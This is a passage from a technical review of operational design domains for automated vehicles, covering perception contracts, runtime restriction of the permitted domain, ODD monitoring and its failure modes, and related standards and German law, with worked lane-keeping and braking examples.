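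They present the method as a supplement to expert-written domains, mainly for older systems and for environments that experts cannot fully describe. They also suggest using differences between an independently written domain and a derived one to direct expert review. This seems to be the method's best use, because it keeps gaps in the data visible. For the example car, the written domain would permit low sun on a wet road but the derived one would not, so the team would have to either record the missing images or restrict where the car may drive.

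## Perception contracts: stating the planner's assumption so that it can be proved

A perception contract is a stated bound on perception error over a set of environments, tight enough to prove that the whole system stays safe. It splits the coverage assumption into a claim about perception, which engineers can test, and a claim about the planner, which they can prove. A domain derived from recorded data, like the one Christensen and colleagues compute, takes no account of whether the model was right or what the planner did with its output. Much of the work on perception contracts comes from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

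### The two conditions

Let *x* be the true state of a vehicle, such as its position and heading, and *e* the environment, such as the light and fog. Perception returns an estimate *h*(*x*, *e*). The planner *g* turns the estimate into an action, which moves the vehicle to its next state *f*(*x*, *g*(*h*(*x*, *e*))). A contract *M* assigns to each true state a set *M*(*x*) of estimates. For a set of environments *E* and a set of safe states *R*, it must satisfy two conditions:

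- **Conformance:** for every *x* in *R* and every *e* in *E*, the estimate *h*(*x*, *e*) lies in *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** for every *x* in *R* and every estimate *y* in *M*(*x*), the next state *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) is also in *R*.

A vehicle that starts in *R* then stays there for as long as the environment stays in *E*. At each step perception returns some value in *M*(*x*), and every such value leads to another safe state.

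The difficulty is choosing the size of *M*(*x*), which must be large enough for a real camera to conform but small enough for a planner to cope with every estimate it contains. Correctness depends on the planner and the vehicle's motion, which engineers can usually write as equations, while conformance depends on a camera and a neural network, which they can only test. Hsieh, Li and colleagues took this approach in their 2022 paper, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, because they expected full formal verification of perception to remain infeasible. A year later, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues introduced the term "perception contract" in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, along with a way to compute contracts from a finite set of images.

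### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car has to keep to the centre of its lane. Its offset *x* is in metres, positive to the right. Perception reports *x* + *w*, where *w* is the error. At each step the controller corrects a fraction *k* of the reported offset, and wind or a sloping road adds a disturbance *d*:

*x*′ = *x* − *k*(*x* + *w*) + *d*

The car is safe while its offset is at most *R* on either side. In the worst case it starts at the edge, with the error and the disturbance both pushing it outwards, and ends the step at (1 − *k*)*R* + *k*|*w*| + |*d*|. Requiring this to be at most *R* gives

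|*w*| ≤ *R* − |*d*|/*k*

With *R* = 0.6 m, disturbances of up to 0.1 m and *k* = 0.5, perception may be wrong by at most 0.4 m. Suppose tests produce these errors:

| Condition | Largest perception error | Largest offset after one step from the edge | Can the planner rely on perception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.15 m | 0.475 m | Yes |
| Rain | 0.35 m | 0.575 m | Yes |
| Low sun | 0.70 m | 0.75 m | No |

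The set *E* therefore contains daylight and rain but not low sun. Even starting from the centre of the lane, a car in low sun could be 0.45 m off after one step and 0.675 m off after two. Changing *k* would not fix this, since the best choice, *k* = 1, raises the tolerable error only to 0.5 m. The team has to cut the error in low sun from 0.7 to 0.4 m, find another 0.3 m of room on each side, or keep the car off the road when the sun is low.

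The 0.4 m limit is stricter than necessary in most of the lane. At the centre, the car stays safe for one step with any error up to 1 m. At the right-hand edge, perception may overstate the offset by 1.6 m but may understate it by only 0.4 m, because an overstatement steers the car back towards the centre. *M*(*x*) therefore depends on the true state. A single error limit for the whole lane would rule out some perception systems that are good enough.

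### Computing what perception must deliver

The lane calculation derived the tolerable error from the required result and a known controller. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela et al., 2023) describes a software tool that automates this step for contracts written as linear inequalities, using an operation called the quotient. Given a contract for the whole system and another for the part that already exists, the quotient is the least demanding contract for the missing part that lets the two parts together meet the system's contract. The missing part has to satisfy the existing part's assumption and, with the help of the existing part's guarantee, deliver the system's guarantee.

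In their example, a car approaches a crosswalk from a distance *d* between 1 and 10. The system's contract requires the car to behave safely towards a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*). The controller's contract promises a probability of at least 1.58*p* − 0.622, provided that the detector recognises pedestrians at a rate *p* of at least 0.6. Perception is the missing part, so *p* has to satisfy

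1.58*p* − 0.622 ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*)

which gives *p* ≥ 1.02 − 0.063*d*. The detector must recognise about 96 percent of pedestrians at distance 1 and 71 percent at distance 5. Beyond about 6.7, only the controller's own minimum of 60 percent applies.

A perception team can test a detector against such a figure, and an ODD document does not provide one. But the figure is an average over a test set, so a detector could meet it and still miss everyone in low sun. The controller's contract also comes from a Markov chain that draws the detector's errors independently at each step. At a 96 percent detection rate, five misses in a row would then happen about once in ten million attempts, but in glare one miss makes the next far more likely.

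A contract can instead limit the number of consecutive misses. Salvi and colleagues worked out such a limit for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their tracker, which remembers earlier detections, loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and they calculated that five more lead to a crash. This limit is closer to what the planner needs than a detection rate, though it still has to hold in every permitted condition.

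### Learning the contract and the domain together

In the lane example, the test team had already sorted the errors by condition. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead finds the acceptable conditions and the contract at the same time. Its main case is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres out and 120 metres up. A neural network marks key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation converts them into the aircraft's position and direction. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes along its approach or abandon the landing.

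Two numbers describe the environment. Ambient light ranges from 0.2 to 1.2, and the sun's angle to the runway from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6 to 34 degrees). The researchers also choose a nominal environment in which the landing is known to work, here a light level of 1.0 and an angle of 0. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Sample aircraft states and environments, render an image for each, and record what perception estimates.
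2. Fit a function for the centre of *M*(*x*) and another for its radius, so that a chosen share of the estimates falls inside.
3. Compute every state the aircraft could reach if perception returned any value in *M*(*x*).
4. If all these states are inside the boxes, accept the environments. If they all lie outside at some moment, report a counterexample. Otherwise, divide the starting states into smaller groups, remove environments in which perception does badly, and learn the contract again.

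After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm accepted an irregularly shaped set of environments. Perception mostly failed when ambient light was below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also failed at 0.95 to 1.1, close to the nominal light, when the sun stood at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare hid the key points. But with the sun at the same angle and ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6, perception worked because the sun made up for the dim surroundings.

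An ODD with one range for light and another for sun angle cannot describe this set, because it would either include the glare or exclude dim scenes that perception handles well. The ISO draft lets one condition depend on another, so an author could state the exception, but only once it was known. Here the algorithm found it by running the perception code and checking the effect on the landing.

The second case is a drone that flies through a sequence of gates, in a photorealistic simulation of the researchers' laboratory. Its environment consists of fog and ambient light. The algorithm needed 23 refinements and accepted a region around clear, bright conditions. In both cases, Li and colleagues then simulated flights in randomly chosen environments from inside and outside the accepted set:

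| System | Environments | Simulated flights | Flights that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | Accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Landing | Removed | 10 | 2 |
| Drone | Accepted | 20 | 20 |
| Drone | Removed | 20 | 1 |

The boundary therefore separates good conditions from bad ones well, and it is not overly cautious.

The result also depends on where the aircraft starts. The accepted set applies to starting heights of 118 to 122 metres. When the researchers widened the range to 100 to 140 metres and allowed more variation in distance, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 flights simulated from it left the boxes. A contract-based domain therefore has to include the vehicle's state as well as the weather.

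### Requiring the error to shrink

Staying inside a safe set is a weak requirement for a vehicle that should return to its path after a disturbance. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace the safe set with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of distance from the target. The conformance condition is unchanged, but correctness now requires the function to decrease for every estimate in *M*(*x*) whenever the vehicle is outside the target region.

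In the lane example, the car's distance from the centre can serve as the function. In daylight, with errors of up to 0.15 m, an offset *x* becomes at most 0.5|*x*| + 0.175. This is smaller than |*x*| whenever the car is more than 0.35 m off centre, so from any starting point, the car settles to within about 0.35 m of the centre. This distance is 0.55 m in rain and 0.9 m in low sun. The team learns how closely the car will keep to the centre in each condition, as well as whether it stays in its lane.

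The 2025 study applies this to the landing system, with a target region in which the aircraft is within 3.6 metres of its reference path. Onboard sensors measure the aircraft's orientation, so the camera supplies only position. The algorithm divides the state space into a fine grid and uses a tool to bound the function's rate of change in each cell. If it cannot show that the function falls everywhere outside the target, it shrinks the set of environments and tries again.

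The researchers used simulator images, with the same ranges of light and sun angle as before, and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. They reduced the light in the Google Earth images to as little as 0.6 of normal and added snow up to a level of 0.4. The algorithm found a contract and a domain for both sources. Li and colleagues call the resulting set of environments an operating design domain (ODD). They derive the ODD from evidence about perception, and the planner's requirement determines its boundary.

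### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

A contract specifies what perception may report for a known true state, but a moving car has only the report. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the preimage of the contract, *M*⁻¹(*y*), the set of all true states that could have produced the report *y*. The software picks the riskiest safe state in this set, and the controller acts as if it were the true one. If the camera puts the car ahead at 30 metres but its true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 35, the controller brakes as if it were 22 metres away.

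The method was tested on lane keeping and cruise control in the driving simulator CARLA. A network learned the preimage from 5,000 pairs of true states and reports, collected over three hours of driving in 20 kinds of weather. The 54 test scenarios covered every combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With its actual detectors, it completed only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73 percent) safe, and the scenarios took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception.

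Miao and colleagues' results divide sharply by steering method:

| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The roads, weather and detectors were the same in every row of the table. In the logs of the 12 remaining failures, Miao and colleagues found that the true state had been outside the learned set, so their safety theorem did not apply. The set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time on test data. The results in the table suggest that how the car steers strongly affects how often the true state falls outside the set, or how much it matters when it does. This is further reason to verify perception and planning together.

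The theorem also assumes that any action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in the less risky ones. This is reasonable for following distance, since braking for a car that seems to be 22 metres away is rarely a mistake if it is actually 35 metres away. It is less reasonable for steering. Suppose the lane-keeping car estimates its offset as 0.01 m in rain, when its true offset could be anything from 0.34 m left to 0.36 m right. The position on the right is slightly riskier, so the controller steers left. If the car was actually 0.34 m to the left, it can end up 0.62 m left of centre, outside the safe zone. Without the correction, it would have ended up at most 0.445 m off. Ranking states by distance from the lane centre therefore fails when the plausible states lie on both sides of it.

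*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tests a related idea on a real quadcopter. A network converts each estimate of a landing pad's position into a region that should contain the true position. The region failed to contain it in fewer than 0.2 percent of test cases. A controller using these regions landed the quadcopter safely, while a baseline without them failed. The experiment shows that a planner can use a learned error bound on real hardware. However, it took place in a laboratory, where the main source of error was poor synchronisation between the camera and the motion-tracking system, and it did not test the effects of weather or glare.

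### What the guarantee owes to sampling and simulation

The definition requires every estimate to lie in *M*(*x*), but contracts learned from samples meet a lower standard. For the landing system, Li and colleagues aimed for 90 percent conformance, with 99.9 percent confidence that the true share was no more than 1 percentage point below the measured one. A standard statistical bound gives the number of samples this takes:

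*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

With *δ* = 0.001 and *ε* = 0.01, *n* is about 34,500, and they used 40,000. The final contract contained 92.4 percent of the estimates. For the drone, whose perception was less stable, they aimed for only 70 percent.

These figures fall far short of what the proof requires. The 30 safe landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6 percent conformed, leaving about 14 estimates per landing outside the contract. The proof therefore did not strictly cover those flights. One landing left the region the algorithm had computed, although it stayed inside the safety boxes. If errors were independent, a landing with 1,000 estimates would need a conformance rate of about 99.999 percent to have a 99 percent chance of no violation.

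The landings were still safe, presumably because an aircraft responds slowly and a single bad estimate barely moves it. This is encouraging, but it is simulation evidence, not part of the proof. With no failures in thirty flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

An average can also hide where the violations occur. If 8 percent of the samples for the lane-keeping car came from low sun, a contract with 90 percent conformance could fail on all of them. Li and colleagues partly guard against this by mapping the conformance rate across the accepted environments. The statistical bound also strictly holds only for a contract fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples used for the bound. A separate test set would easily fix this.

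The bound also applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. The landing simulator represents the sun as a spotlight, and real sunlight on wet concrete may cause the network to make other errors. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) offers some reassurance about simulation in general. It reports two road tests, at 10 and 25 mph, in which a person partly blocked a stop sign, and detection was delayed or missed in the same ways as in simulation. But a contract also depends on the size of the error. If the simulator gives an error of 0.35 m in rain and the real error is 0.45 m, the lane-keeping proof fails.

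Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, point out that earlier work on perception contracts had not examined what happens when the visual distribution changes. To measure this, they propose that engineers first build a model of the system with a range for each error probability and prove that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − *β* for every value in those ranges. The engineers then record runs in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − *γ*, that its error rates fall within the ranges. They can then claim, with confidence 1 − *γ*, that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − *β*.

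This is less misleading than carrying over the old guarantee, because a poor match shows up as low confidence. But engineers need recordings from the new environment together with the true states. Peper and colleagues tested the approach on an artificial waypoint-following task and on Mountain Car, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

### Streets with many objects

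Most published systems with such guarantees are small. The landing aircraft has six state variables and the drone has twelve, but each follows one known path and estimates only its own position and orientation. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets a separate error bound for each region of the state space, because a single worst-case bound makes the computed set of reachable states grow too quickly. The paper reports that an earlier version of the method scaled poorly, and tests the new one on Mountain Car and a one-tenth-scale racing car. In *VISION-SLS* (2026), the planner also steers towards places where perception is more accurate. The method achieved 100 percent safety in a one-tenth-scale driving task, compared with 93 percent for an earlier method, but its guarantee holds only if the error bound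 is valid.

On a city street, the number of road users changes constantly, and a missed pedestrian cannot be measured as a position error in metres. The contract therefore has to limit missed objects, false alarms and misclassifications as well as position errors, for every arrangement of road users that might occur.

One way to reduce the problem is to consider only the missed objects that would change the planner's action. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find where these could be by placing hypothetical objects around the car and testing whether each would change the action. For a simple braking planner, the places where one would form a corridor ahead of the car, which grows with speed and disappears when the car is already braking as hard as it can. The software then examines only those places, and the detections on which the current action depends,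 at high resolution.

On three driving datasets, this used about a quarter of the pixels and produced the same action in about 98 percent of frames as examining the whole image at high resolution. Pham Cong and colleagues prove exact agreement for two classes of planner, one of which is braking planners whose action depends only on the most urgent object. For such planners, a contract could treat objects one at a time and ignore misses outside the corridor, which would make a busy street far more manageable. The proof excludes planners in which several objects, each harmless by itself, together change the action.

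The proof also shows only that the method agrees with a better detector, not that its detections match what is on the street. If low sun hides a pedestrian at high resolution too, the method reproduces the mistake. The theorem's conditions, such as the detector finding the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one, hold only approximately on real images, and the software does not check them while driving.

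Object classes add a difficulty that no numerical bound captures. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interface between two components does not preserve the meaning the contracts depend on. In Uber ATG's system, for example, perception and prediction treated the label "other" differently. A contract for a street has to define what the planner may conclude from each label.

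### Who checks the environment

The guarantee in all these systems covers only *e* in *E*, and a proof completed before the journey cannot establish that *e* will stay in *E*. In simulations outside the accepted sets, eight of ten landings and 19 of 20 drone flights failed. Li and colleagues list runtime monitoring and changes in distribution as open problems for their method.

Some variables are harder to check than others. A car can calculate the sun's height and direction from its clock, position and heading, so the lane-keeping car could recognise most low-sun conditions without relying on its camera. Fog and ambient light need a sensor. The contract's variables may not include a raindrop on the lens. Miao and colleagues state that their method relies on experts to name the dominant environmental factors. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mitra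 calls the errors that a contract quantifies "known unknowns". A factor that nobody named is a novelty in Kaakai and colleagues' sense, and it leaves the contract with the same gap as a written ODD.

A system could also respond to unfamiliar inputs directly, without identifying their cause. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) adapts a safety controller when its measurements fall outside the training distribution, and reports that this kept a small racing car and a four-legged robot safe in simulation. The landing contracts contain no such response. If the glare returns halfway down the approach, another part of the system has to detect it and determine what the aircraft may still do.

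## Restricting the permitted domain during operation

A perception contract or a written ODD protects a moving vehicle only if software checks the present conditions and changes the vehicle's behaviour when they no longer match it. Stopping at every mismatch would be wasteful and sometimes dangerous. In 2018, Ian Colwell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo proposed that when a part fails, the software should instead shrink the permitted domain to what the remaining parts can handle, so that the vehicle can keep driving inside this "restricted operational domain" (ROD). Colwell's thesis from the same year, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, describes the software architecture and a proof of concept.

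### From a failed sensor to a smaller domain

In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) recount an example from Colwell and colleagues in which a sensor failure shortens the vehicle's detection range. The vehicle can still drive, but no longer everywhere in its ODD.

Suppose the example car has a camera and a lidar, which together find pedestrians from 25 metres in all permitted weather. The lidar fails. Earlier tests showed that the camera alone finds pedestrians from 20 metres in the dry and from 12 metres in light rain. Subtracting the 2-metre position error and using the same reaction time and wet-road braking as before gives these speed limits:

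| Weather | Range, both sensors | Speed limit | Range, camera alone | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 25 m | 40 km/h | 20 m | 40 km/h |
| Light rain | 25 m | 40 km/h | 12 m | 28 km/h |

The restricted domain is therefore daylight with up to 40 km/h in the dry and 28 km/h in light rain. In Colwell and colleagues' design, which Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, summarise, four components would handle the failure:

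1. **System health monitors** report that the lidar has stopped working.
2. The **ROD Manager** determines which restrictions now apply.
3. The **ROD Monitor** checks whether the car is operating within them.
4. The **System Supervisor** selects an operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

On a dry day, the lidar failure has no effect until it starts to rain. If it is already raining and the car is travelling at 40 km/h, the failure immediately puts the car outside its domain, although nothing on the road has changed. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs about 1.7 seconds and 16 metres to slow to 28 km/h. For most of that distance, it could not stop for a pedestrian who came into view 12 metres ahead.

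Slowing to 28 km/h is an ordinary planning decision, so the planner has to receive the new limit. Nolte and colleagues note that Colwell and colleagues left the step of feeding monitoring results into the driving software for future work. They argue that a vehicle should adapt its driving to its remaining capabilities, but that it may also need a separate fallback that reacts to critical errors much faster, because such decisions can take seconds.

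The same reasoning applies to faults outside perception. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, a short DLR paper by Mut, Sauter and colleagues, considers a car whose brakes have weakened. The software could lower the maximum speed or increase the minimum distance to other road users, and the car would stop only if no suitable set of limits exists. If the example car's braking fell from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, it would need 26 metres to stop from 40 km/h. Perception gives it 23 usable metres, so its speed limit would drop to 37 km/h. Keeping a longer gap would help behind another car but not when a pedestrian steps into the road, because how early the car sees her depends on the detector.

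Engineers can also define the smaller domains in advance. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) describes a "minimum equipment list" of subsystems that must be free of faults for a given mode of operation. The British engineering company expects one vehicle to have several such lists, each with its own ODD and required behaviours. A list is easier to review than a domain that software computes on the road, but engineers have to anticipate the fault when they write the list.

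### What the restriction assumes about perception

The figure of 12 metres in the example came from tests of the camera without the lidar. Every degraded mode needs evidence of this kind. Six sensors can be working or failed in 64 combinations, and the developer has to test perception in each combination the car may drive with, in all the permitted weather. The coverage assumption then applies to many systems instead of one. A developer who tests only a few degraded modes can still use the method by stopping the car in all the others.

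Colwell's thesis supervisor and co-author, Krzysztof Czarnecki, states the link to perception more explicitly than most. In a diagram of the safety argument, Czarnecki, in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, divides it into guaranteed perception performance under assumptions about the ODD, and guaranteed planning and control performance. A sample requirement asks perception to detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, with:

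- a delay of at most 0.5 seconds
- a probability of missing them of at most 10⁻⁹
- a position error of at most 0.5 metres
- all of this "within ODD conditions"

With the example car's brakes, that requirement supports a speed of about 27 km/h. The probability is hard to verify, because showing a miss rate below 10⁻⁹ with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion independent scenes without a miss. A runtime restriction can change the range in such a requirement when a sensor fails, but it cannot provide evidence for the miss rate.

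Restricting the domain also works only for losses of capability that the vehicle detects. When glare hides a pedestrian from the detector, no part has failed, so the health monitors report no fault and the permitted domain stays the same. Czarnecki lists machine-learning errors separately from hardware and software faults, and recommends monitoring for unfamiliar situations as well as monitoring the sensors and the ODD. To detect the problem caused by glare, the car would need a monitor that estimates how well perception works in the current conditions.

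### A domain and a monitor built from test results

A later Waterloo dissertation, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022), covers this estimate. Sun derives a domain by testing, tries to widen it through training, and then monitors it on the road.

For the first part, Sun tested two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. One is a single network that turns a camera image and a direction command into driving actions. The other uses a network to estimate a few quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a conventional controller to drive. Both had to follow a lane and turn at a junction in 27 conditions, with three levels each of cloud, rain and fog at noon, sunset and night. Sun ran each task 100 times per condition.

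Sun counted a condition as part of the domain if the system broke its safety rules less than 5 percent of the time. The main rule was to stay in lane. The second system also had to estimate the distance to the car ahead with an average error below 0.2 metres. The first system's domain turned out to be empty, since even its best violation rate was 6 percent. The second system's domain depended on the task:

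| Time | Following a lane | Turning at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | All cloud, light and medium rain, light fog | All cloud, light and medium rain |
| Sunset | All cloud, light and medium rain, light fog | All cloud, light rain |
| Night | None | None |

Medium rain at sunset is acceptable for following a lane but not for turning, so a monitor with a single weather limit would be too strict for one task or too lax for the other. The perception requirement also excludes conditions that a test of the driving alone would admit. At night under light cloud, the second system completed every lane-following run with a violation rate of 1 percent, but its distance error of 0.24 metres exceeded the limit. The stated domain is not entirely consistent with these limits. It omits turning in light fog at sunset, although Sun's figures for that condition (a violation rate of 1 percent and a distance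 error of 0.17 metres) meet both.

To widen a domain, Sun generates altered versions of familiar images, with fog, rain or poor light, and retrains the network on them. The retraining is meant to improve the network in the excluded conditions without making it worse in the permitted ones. Colwell instead fits the domain to what the system can currently do.

The monitor is a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that software updates as evidence arrives. One input is how often each perception module failed under similar conditions in the tests. Where a detailed map is available, the monitor also compares the lane lines and landmarks that perception detects with those on the map, and converts the size of the mismatch into a probability that they correspond. If the camera places a lane line a metre from its mapped position, the monitor lowers its estimate of the probability that the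 vehicle is within its domain.

This gives the monitor a reference that fog cannot affect. However, a mismatch can also come from other causes, such as an outdated map or an error in the vehicle's estimated position. The check also covers only things on the map. In low sun, the lane lines may remain visible on one side of the image while glare hides a pedestrian on the other.

Sun tested the monitor in CARLA and on recordings from the university's shuttle bus, adding artificial fog, rain and snow to the bus images. In the simulator, Sun designated certain regions of a town as outside the domain. For the bus, a geofence (a boundary drawn on a map) determined which images counted as inside. Scoring well against these labels shows that the monitor can detect a change of place or conditions, which is useful for enforcing a domain, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor can detect when perception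 is wrong.

### Tying uncertainty to the listed conditions

Sun's network uses failure rates from tests. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) instead starts from hazards and works back to the conditions worth monitoring. Its example is automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and an object detector triggers the emergency brake.

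They list the abilities that the car needs and the kinds of condition each one depends on. For a hazard such as hitting a pedestrian, they then trace the causes through a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the events that could produce it. The bottom of the tree contains attributes with measurable limits. For example, rain is light below 2.5 millimetres an hour and heavy from 7.7, and fog has five levels, from visibility of more than 1,610 metres down to less than 60.

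A Bayesian network combines these attributes with evidence about the training data, the model's robustness and the adequacy of its tests. During operation, software enters the current measurements, and the network returns an expected performance level and a variance.

Suppose a detector finds 99 percent of pedestrians in clear air and 90 percent in fog, and sensor data indicate a 30 percent probability of fog. The expected detection rate is 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 90 = 96.3 percent, but the actual rate is either 99 or 90 percent, depending on whether there is fog. The variance reflects this spread, and a cautious planner would drive as if the rate were 90 percent.

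The causal analysis determines which combinations of conditions the network can represent. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance link object detection to weather, illumination and the angle of the sun, and link a wet road surface to braking. These links are sensible for each attribute by itself, but low sun impairs the example car's detection by reflecting off the wet road, so the surface affects detection too. A network with their links would record the low sun and the wet road but would not connect their combination to a missed pedestrian.

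They also refine the limits automatically by training a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests, on simulation traces. Their sample output shows why someone should review such rules. As printed, one rule puts the car outside its ODD above 43.79 km/h when the sun angle exceeds a certain value, while another puts it inside above 56.64 km/h when there is little rain. A car travelling at 60 km/h in both conditions would therefore be both outside and inside its ODD. If the first rule was meant to cover only speeds between the two thresholds, a car could return to its permitted domain by accelerating past 56.64 km/h.

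### Monitoring the domain of unmanned aircraft

DLR researchers working on unmanned aircraft write the ODD as a formal model and translate it into RTLola, a language for runtime monitors. This keeps the in-flight check consistent with the documented ODD, since engineers do not have to program the limits a second time. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, pursue such monitoring for future air taxis, which will need machine learning for vision-based tasks.

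*Domain Transfer of ODD Monitoring from Aviation to Automotive* (Jünger, Torens and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to cars, using fog as an example. The transfer is difficult because a pilot can get the visibility from an airport's weather report, whereas a car may drive into a patch of fog in a dip that no weather station covers.

### Where domain monitors fail

These designs share four problems, and better software alone solves none of them.

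A car usually has no instrument for measuring attributes such as lorry spray, wet leaves or pedestrians' clothing. The developer can estimate such an attribute from the camera or leave it out of the monitor. If the monitor omits it, the car relies on the coverage assumption for that attribute.

**A camera-based monitor may fail together with the detector.** Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 1 percent of scenes. If the monitor fails independently and overlooks 10 percent of those misses, one scene in a thousand is dangerous. If the glare that causes the misses also blinds the monitor, one scene in a hundred is still dangerous and the monitor adds nothing. Dario and colleagues' model-scope monitor showed a similar weakness on noisy runway images, and Tesla's detector for degraded camera visibility may have the same problem.

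An alarm can come too late. Suppose a cloudburst cuts the example car's detection range to 10 metres, and the rain sensor averages its readings over 10 seconds to avoid false alarms. At 40 km/h, the car travels 111 metres before the alarm. If a pedestrian steps out during that time, the car hits her at about 32 km/h. Setting the alarm threshold well below the rain limit gives some warning when rain increases gradually. To anticipate a sudden cloudburst, the car needs information about conditions ahead, such as weather radar data or a report from another vehicle.

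**Readings near a limit cause flicker.** Brettin and colleagues point out that a vehicle may switch rapidly in and out of its domain if conditions hover around a sharp ODD limit, such as 90 percent humidity. If rain stays at 2.5 millimetres an hour and the sensor takes one slightly noisy reading a second, the car would cross a limit set at 2.5 about 30 times a minute. Engineers commonly prevent this with two thresholds. For example, the car could leave its domain above 2.5 and return only below 2.0. Delaying the exit would also stop the flicker, but it would make a late alarm even later, so it is better to delay the return.

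After a correct and timely alarm, the car still has to reach safety. The usual response is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle stops itself in a condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The software that performs the manoeuvre must also detect what is on the road. Brettin and colleagues examine a car that calls a remote operator at a construction site because its own system cannot handle one. If the radio link fails halfway through, the car has to rely on that same system to stop safely in a place it was not designed for. Braking in a straight line is not a general solution either, because several of the same researchers found in earlier simulations that a following car could well hit the vehicle from behind.

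They propose that remote driving should be permissible only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator. The principle is useful beyond remote driving. If the example car's detector stops working at the same rain rate at which the car has to begin its stop, the car performs the manoeuvre without a working detector. The fallback therefore has to work in somewhat worse conditions than those permitted for normal driving, with a margin large enough for the car to finish stopping.

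### What standards and German law require

*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* points out that a developer who limits a safety case to the ODD must also show that the vehicle will not leave it. The main standards describe how the vehicle should react at the ODD boundary more fully than how it should detect that boundary. Under J3016, an automated driving system performs a fallback when it leaves its ODD or when a failure affects its performance. ISO 34503 calls for a minimal risk manoeuvre, or a handover to a user who is ready to take over, when the vehicle reaches the boundary. But the scope of the published version, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), excludes requirements for monitoring the attributes of the ODD. A developer can therefore follow its format and still list conditions that the vehicle cannot check.

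Germany's Road Traffic Act goes further. In Brettin and colleagues' translation, it requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have equipment that recognises its own system limits. The vehicle must put itself into a state of minimal risk when it reaches a system limit or the edge of its defined operating range, or when a malfunction impairs the driving function. The clause does not specify how early or how reliably the vehicle must recognise a limit.

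A strict reading of the clause also leaves little room for a restricted domain. A failed lidar arguably impairs the driving function. If so, the example car would have to stop even on a dry day, when its camera is good enough for 40 km/h. A manufacturer might argue that an approved mode without the lidar is within the system's limits. Brettin and colleagues find a similar ambiguity for remote help, since the law seems to require a minimal risk manoeuvre at the boundary rather than allow the car to continue under an operator's guidance.

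A separate German regulation on remotely driven vehicles requires the permitted domain to cover geography, network coverage, weather, time and traffic. It also requires a function for the minimal risk manoeuvre, but does not specify its design in detail.

### Violations as evidence about the document

Developers can also use a monitor's log to check whether the ODD document fits the place where the vehicles drive. Philip Koopman, a researcher on automated vehicle safety, explains how in Safe Autonomy's *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020). A developer might design a car for Las Vegas and leave snow out of its ODD. On the rare day when it snows there, the weather forces the car out of its ODD without any fault in the car. If such violations are frequent, the document describes the wrong conditions, and the developer should revise it and test the system in the missing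 conditions.

Koopman proposes measuring both how often violations occur and what fraction of them the vehicle detects. That fraction is hard to measure because a vehicle cannot log a violation it did not detect. Koopman suggests finding undetected violations through root cause analysis after failures and incidents.

That method probably makes detection look better than it is. Suppose a fleet's cars detect and log 200 violations in a month, and investigators trace two incidents to violations that the cars missed. The cars seem to have detected 99 percent of violations. But if only one in a hundred missed violations leads to an incident, the cars missed about 200 and detected only about 50 percent.

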